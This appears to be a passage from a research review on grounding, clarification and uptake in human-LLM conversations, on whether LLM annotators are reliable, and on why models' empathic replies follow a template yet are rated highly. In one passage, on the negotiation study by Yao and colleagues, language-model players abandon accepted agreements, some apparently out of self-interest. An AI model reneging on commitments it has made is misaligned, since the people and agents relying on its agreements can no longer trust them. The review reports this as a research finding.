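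### Users and assistants in recorded chats

These results describe models from 2023 writing single turns in other people's conversations. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how people and models behave in actual chats. They used 55,344 conversations with OpenAI models from a public collection called WildChat and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they included 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, which fall into three groups:

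| Group | Acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing: signals understanding | Next turn, follow-up, acknowledgement | "Can you make it longer?" |
| Disambiguating: tries to prevent a misunderstanding | Clarification, overresponse | "Do you want a story or a plan to write one?" |
| Addressing: responds to a failure | Repair, reformulation, restart | "Just give me the story, nothing else" |

An overresponse gives the user more than they reasonably asked for and may happen to cover what they meant. A restart is a new session in which the user retries an earlier request within 30 minutes.

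About 23% of users' turns with the models contained a repair or reformulation, compared with 7% of users' turns with a human assistant. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions were restarts. People therefore seem to do a lot of correcting when they talk to models, though the tasks in the three collections differ, so the rates are hard to compare directly.

The 2025 study is often cited for finding that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up. Both ratios compare the models with their own users. Users clarified in 6% of turns and models in 2%, but the human assistants in the MultiWOZ dataset also clarified in only 2%. On this evidence, the models asked for clarification about as often as humans in the assistant role.

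The difference between the roles of user and assistant probably doesn't explain why users followed up almost sixteen times as often as the models. Users naturally make more requests than assistants do, and "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up, but in MultiWOZ users followed up only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants. The models more often gave extra material instead, overresponding in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

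The two studies reach opposite conclusions about acknowledgements, with the model producing too few in 2023 and the models producing too many in 2025. The models and conversations had changed, but so had the definition of an acknowledgement. The later scheme counts repeating part of the user's words, as in "I can help you write a story", even when the reply goes on to write the story, so Reply B would count. Shaikh and colleagues say that such replies give a false sense of understanding, since users still have to make so many repairs. This is plausible, but showing it would require checking whether users had to make repairs in the same exchanges in which the model had acknowledged them.

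Users who had just addressed a failure were also more likely to do so again in their next turn. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns addressed a failure, but after one such turn the chance that the next would do so was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figure rose from 8% to 32%. A difficult request or a demanding user could cause both failures, so this doesn't show that the first caused the second.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained a Llama model to predict what kind of act the user's next message would contain, without seeing the assistant's reply. It scored 0.61, which means that, given one message that led to a certain kind of act and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly 61% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few examples, scored 0.51. So a user's request carries a little information about whether the conversation will run into trouble, regardless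 of what the assistant says.

RIFTS is a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat, built with this forecaster. The model should ask for clarification if the forecaster predicts that the user will face a misunderstanding or ambiguity, ask a follow-up if it predicts that the user will develop the task, and otherwise do neither. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23.2% accuracy. They were right on 96% of the tasks that needed no question and about 2% of the rest.

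The low score mostly reflects a habit of not asking questions. A model that never asked anything would score 24% on the test set, because 139 of the 578 tasks need no question. Asking for clarification every time would score 50%, because half the tasks call for it. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.5% when it used the forecaster to decide when to ask, which is only slightly better than always asking. That forecaster was also closely related to the one used to choose the tasks, so the test favored it.

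RIFTS scores only the type of the model's first reply. It doesn't check whether a clarifying question was sensible or whether the model could use the answer. For the prompt "What causes tailbone pain?", the expected reply is a clarifying question, but many users would probably prefer a short list of common causes, followed by a question about whether they had fallen.

### Accepting without coordinating

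In a joint task, researchers can compare grounding acts with the result. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1 through typed messages. A "helper" could see a target pattern of four pieces, and a "worker" had to recreate it from 24 similar pieces. Half the participants were helpers and half were workers. In half of the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress.

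Without the pictures, the pairs got significantly fewer puzzles right, yet workers asked fewer clarification questions and helpers made fewer repairs. Most messages were acceptances, such as "ok done". Earlier studies of human pairs had suggested the opposite, that people who can't see each other's work compensate by asking more questions and making more repairs.

One participant, working without shared pictures, asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the participant's progress and moved on to the next piece, when it could have asked where the last piece was. The participant's question counts as a clarification, but the model's answer did nothing to resolve it.

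Poelitz and colleagues conclude that people and the model reduced their grounding effort when they couldn't see mistakes. But reduced effort doesn't explain all of the fall in repairs, because a helper can't correct a misplaced piece they can't see. The study also had no human pairs of its own and only ten people in each combination of role and view. Still, it shows why a high rate of acceptance is poor evidence of understanding, since acceptances were most dominant in the condition where pairs made more errors.

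Another example from Poelitz and colleagues is less convincing. A person tells the model to place a striped piece and rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model places the same piece without rotating it, and the person has to repeat the instruction. The researchers describe this as forgetting a repair, but the target pattern had changed, and nobody had told the model that the rotation would carry over.

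A stronger test is whether an agreement affects what the parties do. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, ran 720 two-player negotiation games between language models, each lasting four rounds. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each player had private projects that needed different mixes of resources from a shared pool. The players exchanged up to five messages each, then submitted their purchases simultaneously. If their combined purchases exceeded the pool's supply of any resource, neither earned any points.

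When the players' goals conflicted most, they earned 63% of the best possible joint reward if they could talk and 18% if they couldn't. Even when they could talk, they asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds, and a model annotator found that they had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of those failed rounds.

Yao and colleagues describe two ways this happened. In some rounds, a player proposed a split, then worked out a new one in its private notes without mentioning its proposal. In others, a player dropped an accepted plan after noticing a purchase that would earn it more. The first looks like a failure to use what had been said, but the second could be self-interest, and they acknowledge that future work needs to separate the two. In both cases, a count of grounding acts would have included a proposal and an acceptance, even though the purchases didn't depend on either.

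In games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen, showing both players each other's projects from the start cut the rate of mistaken assumptions about the other player from 37.5% of rounds to 1%. But the rate of abandoned agreements only fell from 14.8% to 13.8%, even though each player could see what the other needed.

### How questions affect the user

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Is That Clear?* that assistants had begun to ask clarifying questions more often by late 2026. Their experiment shows that such questions can affect the user as well as the reply. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three fixed requirements. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences, then based its reply on their answers. It replied to the others immediately, using a randomly chosen option for each preference.

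The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance, and each person saw three, two of which broke a requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might say they preferred to install it themselves. The assistant would then recommend a lock they could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
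| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All these differences were significant. The questions helped, because people who had answered them requested fewer changes based on personal preference (11% of replies, down from 19%). But these people also checked the replies less, accepting 60% of the faulty ones when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about and 43% when it concerned something else.

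In the lock example, the reply takes up the user's answer but ignores the deadline. The user may notice that the assistant used the answer and assume that it also used the deadline. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of getting a personalised reply, because the two always went together. This limitation matters less for judging counts of questions than the finding that questions made people more willing to accept mistakes.

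A similar gap appeared when people learned from a model. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had Llama 3.1 70B explain black holes, sleep or a board game to 277 people. For some of them, the model was instructed to check their understanding and adapt its explanations. With these instructions, it asked more questions to check understanding, and people rated it higher for building the explanation with them (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7). But they did no better on a comprehension test (74.6%, compared with 75.1%).

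Adapting to the answers seems to have been harder than asking the questions. In 14 of the conversations with the instructed version, the person signalled that they hadn't understood. The model's next explanations were simpler on average for sleep and black holes, but more complex for the board game. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure this precisely, and shorter sentences are only one way to adapt an explanation. The test scores are better evidence that the extra questions didn't help the average learner.

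### Whether earlier messages affect the answer

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured whether models use what they are told, regardless of whether they acknowledge it. They gave models the same task either in one message or split across several. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives one fact per message.

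Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but eight melt, so the correct answer for 60 snowballs is five hours. A model that ignored the melting would answer three. If it wrote "Got it, two melt every 15 minutes" and then answered three, its reply could count as an acknowledgement under the 2025 grounding scheme, but it would fail a test that checks the answer.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores fell by 39% on average when another model, playing the user, gave the information in pieces. The rewording did not cause the drop, because models that received all the pieces together in a list kept 95% of their original score.

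The models could often use the scattered information, but they did so unreliably. Their scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guessing the missing details, and then relied on those answers when new facts arrived. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages.

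One comparison suggests that the earlier conversation itself causes part of the drop in scores. GPT-4o scored 59.1% when a simulated user gave it the facts over several messages, and 76.6% when the user then restated every fact in a final message. It scored 90.9% when it received the same facts as a list with no conversation before them. Missing information can't explain the gap between 76.6% and 90.9%, because the model had every fact in both cases.

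Newer models showed the same problem in later tests. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. It also reports that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports losses in all five models tested, from 13.7 points for Luna to 22.4 for Qwen. The models that did best with complete instructions did not always lose the least.

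*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the finding to answering questions, with and without a document search system. It also identifies poor search results as a second cause. Dividing a question into pieces changes what the search system finds, so the model may answer wrongly even if it used everything the user said.

These experiments come closer to measuring uptake than the counts do, because the right answer depends on each relevant contribution. But the simulated user reveals facts in small pieces and doesn't complain about a wrong answer, though a real user might. The method also needs tasks whose answers can be scored, so it would be hard to apply to the student with the forgotten proofs, who could benefit from several different replies.

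### Human rates as a target

The counts show that the models tested between 2023 and early 2025 usually answered without asking anything first, even when a request was vague. They don't show whether the models should have asked as often as people do.

People ask questions for reasons other than checking understanding. A supporter may ask how someone feels about a new job partly to show interest, and a teacher may ask a question to give a student practice in English. Rates from spoken conversation may also be the wrong target for a typed chat, since the Meetup players rarely repeated information back when typing.

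The right number of clarifying questions also depends on how much time a misreading would waste. Suppose a misreading wastes five minutes of the user's time and a question takes 30 seconds to answer. If the question would always prevent the misreading, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a misreading is above 10% (30 seconds / 5 minutes). If the user asked for a short poem, reading the wrong version might waste only 20 seconds, which is less time than answering the question would take. A model can also answer two likely readings at once, much faster than a person could, but the user then has more to read.

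A count of follow-up questions would be more useful if researchers also checked whether each answer affected the model's next reply. Suppose the model asks the student, "When you write one from memory, which step goes first?" Researchers could continue the conversation once with "I can't remember how to start" and once with "I start fine but lose the middle". If the model gives the same advice both times, its question still counts as a follow-up even though the student's answer made no difference.

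## Can language models do the annotation reliably?

Most recent studies of grounding and uptake use a model annotator, a language model that researchers prompt to apply a coding scheme in place of a human coder. Its mistakes can change a study's conclusions. For example, if the annotator misses half of the clarification questions, the assistants will seem to ask half as many as they do.

Researchers often report an annotator's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the annotator's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases it finds). Suppose some conversations contain 20 clarification questions, and the annotator applies that label to 25 messages, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25 = 0.60 and its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, so:

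F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

### Favourable results

In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's turns with people's, using GPT-4 as the annotator. They first tested GPT-4 on a tenth of the human conversations from each of their three collections. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations by hand, giving each message one label even if it did several things. After discussing their disagreements, they reached a kappa of 0.72. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4's macro F1 averaged 0.89. It scored 0.91 on follow-up questions and 0.85 on clarification questions.

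Without examples, GPT-4 scored only 0.70 on follow-ups and 0.40 on clarifications. Both are questions about something the other person has said, so an annotator can't rely much on their form to classify them.

The 0.85 is also uncertain because the test conversations probably contained only about 20 clarifications by the teachers, supporters and persuaders, nearly all from the English lessons. If an annotator found 17 out of 20, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

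Newer models have done well in some tests. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to label medical consultations in English, Hindi and Telugu. Two people labelled ten conversations in each language, and their kappa with each other was between 0.68 and 0.72. GPT-5.1's kappa with the average of their labels was higher, between 0.80 and 0.85. In the study of therapists' moves, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about as well as the psychologists.

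Better instructions also help. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes work by Dunivin, who rewrote coding manuals for models, adding tighter definitions, borderline cases and prompts that ask for reasons. The models then matched human performance on a complex set of social and historical codes. But the article warns that such early successes may hide unsolved problems.

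A good result for one model may not hold for another. *Predicting Teamwork Performance Using a Large Language Model* (Kartigueyan and Salisbury) studied videos of a game in which one player defuses a virtual bomb while the other reads out instructions. Two models from 2024 were given the same prompt, with 14 labels for kinds of repair and grounding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the researchers' own labels for 80.5% of utterances, but GPT-4o matched only 48.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed over five runs, so similar results across runs don't show that a model's labels are correct.

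Kartigueyan and Salisbury then had Claude label all the videos. Players repeated each other's words more often when they succeeded, though the difference was significant only on a lenient test. This fits the earlier evidence that repetition is useful when people must get details exactly right. But the test of Claude's accuracy covered only 128 utterances, with few examples of some labels and none of others, so Claude's overall score doesn't show how well it recognised repetition.

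### Repair that the listener starts

The evidence is least favourable for repair, particularly for turns in which a listener signals trouble and leaves the speaker to fix it. *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on two collections of recorded talk. In NOXI, an expert and a novice discuss a topic in French over a video link. In CABB-S, Dutch speakers stand face to face and try to identify unfamiliar geometric objects from each other's descriptions.

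Human coders had already marked the repairs in CABB-S. Ngo and colleagues added labels to NOXI and describe the human coders' reliability as "considerable". They then asked models to label the repairs using structured chain-of-thought prompts, which take a model through set reasoning steps before it answers. These prompts also produce an explanation for each label, so the researchers could examine why the models and the people disagreed.

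The models' labels matched the human labels only weakly in both collections. They were especially poor at recognising that a listener was signalling a problem at all. Ngo and colleagues conclude from the explanations that the models relied on patterns of wording instead of the surrounding conversation and gave plausible but misleading accounts of what was happening.

Wording alone isn't enough to identify a repair, as the utterance "with a sunshade" from the Dutch recordings shows. It is part of the description if the person describing an object says it, but it can be a check on what the other person meant if the person looking for the object says it. Human coders marked it as a repair for this reason, although it contains no "what?" or "sorry?".

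The misleading explanations matter because researchers may check a label by reading the model's reason for it. A model can write a plausible explanation of why "with a sunshade" is a description, and a reader who doesn't go back to the recording may accept it. Human coders should therefore label the conversation before they see the model's label or explanation.

### What sound and context add

A program trained specifically to find these repairs can do much better when it has more than the words. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025), in *"Mm, Wat?" Detecting Other-initiated Repair Requests in Dialogue*, built such a detector for the Dutch recordings. They combined general-purpose representations of the words and sound with features chosen from research on conversation, such as pauses, pitch, loudness, grammar and repeated words:

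| What the detector used | F1 |
|---|---|
| General representation of the sound | 0.71 |
| General representation of the words | 0.79 |
| Both general representations | 0.82 |
| Chosen features of wording and sound | 0.82 |
| All of these | 0.95 |

Pauses were among the most useful features. Even the wording features contained some information about sound, because transcribers had added question marks where they heard a questioning tone. Ordinary speech-recognition transcripts may not preserve this information as well.

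Context improved repair detection only when it included talk from both before and after the utterance. The detector's F1 score was 0.84 with the utterance alone, between 0.82 and 0.84 with only earlier talk added, and 0.80 with only later talk added. Adding a little of both raised the score to 0.95, but including as much of the conversation as would fit gave only 0.88. An annotator may therefore need the next turn to recognise a repair, but it can do worse with the whole transcript than with a little context from each side.

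The lack of audio should be less of a problem in typed chat, where people can't rely on a rising tone and have to put their confusion into words. Annotation still requires context, because a user who types "the second one?" may be checking what the assistant meant or choosing from a list.

The 0.95 doesn't show how the detector would perform on a normal conversation, because Ngo and colleagues tested it on about equal numbers of repairs and ordinary utterances. (The exact number is unclear because their counts add up to 599, but they report a total of 712.) In a later study, *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (2026), the same team tested the detector on recordings with their natural proportion of repairs. Its macro F1 on the Dutch recordings was 0.69.

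A drop of this size is to be expected when a category becomes rare. On the balanced data, the detector found 96% of repairs and mistook about 7% of ordinary utterances for repairs. If 1,000 utterances contained only 20 repairs, the detector would find about 19 of them but also raise about 69 false alarms, so nearly four out of five of its "repair" labels would be wrong. Its F1 for repairs would be about 0.35. Its F1 for ordinary talk would still be 0.96, bringing the macro F1 up to 0.66.

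The later study also tested a prompted language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which received the transcript, sound and video but no training for the task:

| Macro F1 | French video calls | Dutch face-to-face talk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen model | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Trained detector, words and sound | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Trained detector, words, sound and visual features | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A program that never reported a repair would score about 0.50 here, because its F1 would be close to 1 for ordinary talk and 0 for repairs. The prompted model did worse on the French recordings and hardly better on the Dutch ones. It is a small model, so a larger one might do much better. The exact figures are also uncertain, because some are inconsistent. For instance, the Qwen model's F1 on the Dutch recordings is higher than both the precision and the recall reported beside it.

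Training also helped with French social media conversations. In *SPOT*, Berriche, Nouri and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on labelled posts beat prompted language models by more than 10 points of F1. Researchers who have enough labelled examples may therefore do better to train a small annotator than to prompt a large one. But researchers often lack those examples, which is why they turn to a prompted model.

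### How prompts define uptake and repair

An annotator can follow its instructions perfectly and still not measure uptake if the instructions define it too broadly. The study of medical consultations labels repeating an answer and taking it up separately. A doctor's turn counts as an "echo" if it begins by repeating or closely rewording something from the patient's last turn. "Question-answer uptake" means that the next speaker acknowledges, responds to or builds on an answer.

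In one of Shailya and colleagues' examples, a patient mentions a stiff neck, and the doctor says "This neck stiffness" and asks whether the patient was doing something at the time. This turn would reasonably count as both an echo and uptake, because the doctor repeats the patient's words to ask about them.

But "acknowledges" lets in replies that build on nothing. Suppose the student's message about forgetting proofs had been an answer to "How is your revision going?" The two labels would then apply as follows:

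| Reply | Echo | Question-answer uptake |
|---|---|---|
| A. "I see, that makes sense" | No | Yes |
| B. Restates the message | Yes | Yes |
| C. "Close the book and write one out" | No | Yes |

The echo label separates B from C. But A gets the same labels as C, so a researcher who counted uptake without an echo would count both A ("I see, that makes sense") and C, the instruction that uses the student's diagnosis. Removing "acknowledges" and "responds to" from the definition would fix this, but the annotator would then have to decide what counts as building on an answer, which is the hard part of the annotation.

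*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) takes a very different approach to repair and looks at how a conversation turns out. Two partners saw the same room from different positions and could exchange messages for up to ten rounds before one of them answered a question about it. For example, they might have to work out how many shelves there were without counting the same shelf twice.

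Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, then judged each conversation, given both views of the room and the correct answer. It had instructions to ignore isolated phrases such as "let me revisit" and to decide whether the partners had followed a wrong line of reasoning and, if so, whether they had recovered. Human pairs recovered in 79% of the conversations that went wrong. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, recovered in 28% when paired with a copy of itself.

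This definition has an advantage over counting phrases, because a model gets no credit for announcing that it will reconsider, and the partners must act on the correction. But it measures recovery from any kind of error, and some errors have little to do with uptake. If both models fail to see a shelf, neither can correct the other, however carefully they use each other's messages. And if one partner takes up a correction about a cabinet but the pair later miscounts the shelves, the judge may class the whole conversation as a failure.

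Knowing the correct answer may also influence the judge, so partners who reason badly but guess correctly could look as if they had recovered. To make the labels more dependable, Sikarwar and colleagues ran the judge twice and kept only the conversations that received the same label both times. This removes unstable labels, but not mistakes the judge makes both times. It may also remove the most difficult conversations, which would make the remaining labels look more certain than the judge's labels overall.

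### How agreement scores can mislead

A single score for many labels can hide poor performance on the label of interest, as with Switchboard's summary tag. In the medical study, GPT-5.1's kappas of 0.80 to 0.85 cover all the labels together, including whether a doctor asked one question or several and whether a patient sounded certain, so they don't show how well the model recognised uptake.

Comparing people with models on rare labels requires even more care. In the charity appeals from 2023, GPT-4 labelled 0.28% of the human persuaders' turns as clarifications. Wrongly labelling about one turn in 350 would produce that figure even if the persuaders had asked no clarification questions.

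Disagreement between people also limits what an agreement score can measure. Suppose two coders sort 100 replies into "uptake" and "no uptake" and disagree about 20 of them. An annotator can match only one coder on each of those 20, so its average agreement with the two coders can be at most 90%, compared with 80% between the coders themselves. An annotator can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other, as GPT-5.1 did, without being more accurate than they are, because the score doesn't measure whether it was right about the disputed replies.

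Those disputed replies may matter most. Even experts often disagreed when they rated classroom uptake, and B is hard to classify even with plenty of time. If researchers settle each dispute by discussion and report only the final labels, the annotator's score will depend partly on which coder was more persuasive.

A model may also misjudge text that resembles its own. It may label a polished paraphrase as good listening because it would have written something similar. This may be why the model judge rated GPT-5-Nano's stock approval more highly than a human did, though one counselling session can't establish a general bias.

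Using a different company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since models from different companies can have similar styles. The medical study used GPT-5.1 to label consultations written by Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the room study, the judge was also one of the models under test and came from the same family as the best performer. Bias towards its own family would have raised Gemini 3 Pro's recovery rate, so it wouldn't explain why that rate was so far below the human one.

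An annotator can also be less accurate on model text because the text is harder to code. The psychologists seem to have had this problem with a model's therapy turns. The 2023 test of GPT-4 used human conversations and gave an F1 of 0.89. GPT-4 then had to label GPT-3.5's replies, which often combined acknowledgement, reassurance and advice in one message, so that score may not apply to them.

### How to validate a model annotator

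A useful validation reports precision, recall and agreement between human coders for each label, along with the number of examples. Random samples contain too few examples of rare labels for this. If restatements made up 0.5% of turns, as summaries did in the Switchboard telephone calls, researchers would have to read about 20,000 turns to find 100. They can read fewer turns by checking a large share of those the model labelled as restatements and a smaller random share of the rest, then weighting the results to match the full collection. They need to check some of the rest to find restatements the model missed.

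Researchers also need to test whether the annotator responds to what a reply does or only to how it sounds. They could write pairs of replies that use similar words but differ in whether they advance the conversation. The student's message allows pairs like these:

| | Restates | Advances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the student's words | "So you read the proofs every night instead of doing them." | "So tonight, do the proofs instead of reading them." |
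| Uses new words | "Going over the pages each evening isn't making them stick." | "Close the book and write one out." |

An annotator that relies on repeated words would give both replies in a pair the same label. It would label half of the replies correctly but never a whole pair, so the score should count correctly labeled pairs. The replies in each pair should also be about equally long and equally polite. Otherwise the annotator could succeed by preferring longer replies or replies that end with a question.

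The earlier check for dependence, which keeps the reply and changes the message, can also test an annotator. If the annotator still labels C as uptake when the student blames tiredness, it is probably judging whether the advice sounds helpful.

Finally, human coders need to see later turns to judge replies like B. They could label each reply once from the message and reply alone, then again after reading the next few turns. If they changed 15% of their labels on the second reading, an annotator that saw only the message and reply would lack the information to identify which labels to change.

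The coders shouldn't see whether the student passed the exam or which replies a model wrote. They should label replies from both people and models, so that researchers can compare the annotator's errors on each. Suppose the annotator finds uptake in 60% of both the human and the model replies, while the coders find it in 60% of the human replies and 45% of the model replies. The annotator would miss a 15-point difference between people and models, even though its rate for the human replies matched the coders'.

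## Can a reply please the user without taking up what was said?

ELIZA mostly repeated users' own words back to them, yet Weizenbaum reported that people who played along felt as if they were talking to a sympathetic person (recounted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). Researchers still often judge supportive dialogue by asking people how helpful or empathic a reply was. Such ratings can be used to measure uptake only if replies that build on what the user said score higher than replies that merely sound attentive.

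### A template that readers like

Readers tend to rate language models' sympathetic messages above people's. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, examined the messages to find out why. They collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven writers with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote 101 each.

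Human coders then marked the phrases that served each of ten "tactics". Paraphrasing restates or interprets the person's situation, and validation treats the person's feelings as reasonable. The others are advice, information, emotional expression ("I'm so sorry"), empowerment ("You've got this"), reappraisal (offering another way to see the situation), self-disclosure, questions and offers of help. Three coders labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement was 0.78 by Krippendorff's alpha. One of them labelled the rest.

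One sentence can contain two tactics. In "It's understandable that you're upset about the exam", the words "It's understandable" would count as validation and the rest as paraphrasing, so a reply needs only a passing mention of the person's situation to count as paraphrasing. The paraphrasing label also covers guesses such as "You must be terrified", so it doesn't separate restatements from interpretations.

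Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote each reply as a string of letters, one for each tactic in order, and searched for a pattern that fitted as many replies as possible. The longest version was:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

P is paraphrasing, V validation, A advice, I information, X emotional expression, E empowerment and R reappraisal. Brackets allow any of the tactics inside them, a plus sign means one or more, and a question mark means optional. In a typical match, the reply starts by paraphrasing and validating. It then gives advice or information tied back to the person's situation, alternating with more reassurance. A reply counted as a match if it began with this sequence or if a shorter version of the sequence covered the whole reply.

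Separately, 500 people rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale, without knowing who or what had written them:

| Writer | Replies with paraphrasing | Replies matching the template | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychology training | 91% | 40% | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 83% | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 85% | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 97% | 90% | 4.20 |

In the model replies that matched it, the template covered 85% to 92% of the sequence of tactics. A second study tested the same template on replies to 1,000 other posts. It matched 69% of GPT-4o's replies, 83% of Llama 3.3's and 60% of Qwen3's, but only 6% of the most upvoted Reddit comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the replies this time, with an average F1 of 0.70 against the human labels from the first study.

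The template is loose enough that a reply could fit it without giving any advice, by alternating validation and paraphrasing three times (VPVPVP). But it does not include self-disclosure, which appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments and in none of the models' replies in the first study. A comment that began with "That happened to me too" could not match, however closely it followed the post. The models were also instructed to be empathic, unlike the Reddit commenters. These differences probably account for some of the gap between 6% and the models' rates.

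Each model is also in effect a single writer, while 27 people wrote the human replies in the first study, and each of them may have had their own formula. But this wouldn't explain why models from three companies shared the same formula, so the finding that models are formulaic seems sound.

It is less clear that readers liked the replies because of the template. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest this, but they compared ratings between writers, not between replies that fitted the template and replies that didn't. The researchers could have checked whether readers preferred the 40% of trained writers' replies that fitted it to the rest.

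The template also leaves open whether a reply took up the post. Consider two replies to the student who keeps forgetting proofs:

- "It's frustrating to revise every night and still forget. Close the book and write one out, because doing a proof is what fixes it in memory."
- "It's frustrating to revise every night and still forget. Try to sleep more, because rest helps memory."

Both replies consist of validation, paraphrasing, advice and information, in that order, so both fit the template perfectly, but only the first uses the student's diagnosis. Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that using one template for many situations suggests some insensitivity to context, but they add that the replies refer back to what people wrote. The content of a reply may therefore depend closely on the message even though the order of tactics hardly does. A coder could test this by applying the earlier check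 for dependence to the advice.

### What ratings of feeling heard measure

Some studies measure whether people felt heard, which sounds closer to uptake than empathy does, but a kind reply that misread the message could still get full marks on the scale in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Its items cover whether the response made the reader feel comforted, cared for and validated, and none covers whether it got the story right.

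In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, people felt more heard after reading a language model's replies (average rating 5.43) than after reading replies by human experts (4.15) or non-experts (4.39). The ratings can't show whether the model made better use of what people had said or was just warmer.

Ratings can change when the reply stays the same. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to patients' questions. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation and active listening, and readers rated them as more empathic. But readers also rated an answer higher if they believed a physician wrote it, regardless of who actually did. They gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's answers presented as a physician's. Changing the label doesn't change how far an answer depends on the patient's question, so at least part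 of the rating measures something else.

Two other studies compared ratings with a separate measure of performance. *PAIR* (2026) describes a conversational agent that estimates its user's emotional state. Users gave it an average of 5.45 out of 7 for understanding them, but these ratings were only weakly related to the accuracy of its estimates. The users never saw the estimates, and most of their ratings were fairly close together, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Still, users evidently couldn't tell from the conversation when the agent had misjudged them.

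*GAUGE* (2026) examined agents that carry out tasks for a simulated user. Three people rated their satisfaction with 150 conversations and agreed well with each other. Yet the conversations they found satisfying failed about as often as the full sample, 57% of which failed. Their ratings would have favoured a successful conversation over a failed one only 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Two language models closely reproduced the human ratings, so replacing the raters with a model would not fix the problem. This isn't a direct test of uptake, because an agent can take up everything a user says and still fail at the task, but it shows that satisfaction ratings can miss failures that matter to the user.

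### Being listened to by a machine with a script

The ideal experiment on restatement would give everyone the same reply, with a paraphrase added for half of them. No one seems to have run exactly this experiment, but *A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025) comes close. A robot asked 60 people nine increasingly personal questions. For one group it only asked the questions. For a second it also made sounds such as "oh wow!" while they spoke. For a third it made such sounds and then responded to each answer, using GPT-4o with instructions to paraphrase, reflect feelings and show acceptance.

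The third group reported the strongest sense of being listened to and disclosed the most about themselves. Paraphrasing may not have been the reason, since the responses they got also contained validation, and the other groups got no response at all between questions. All three groups got the same nine questions, and GPT-4o was instructed not to ask any of its own. People could therefore feel listened to even though nothing they said could change what the robot asked next, much like the students whose teacher seemed to be following a script in the *Odyssey* lesson.

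In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI voice model interview 15 students about their use of AI. Of its 428 turns, 27% were bare acknowledgements and 7% paraphrased the student's answer. Only 5% were coded as asking for more detail about an answer. The true share could be higher, because turns with several questions had a separate code. Students who praised the bot's listening mentioned the paraphrases. They found repeated remarks like "wow, that's interesting" hollow.

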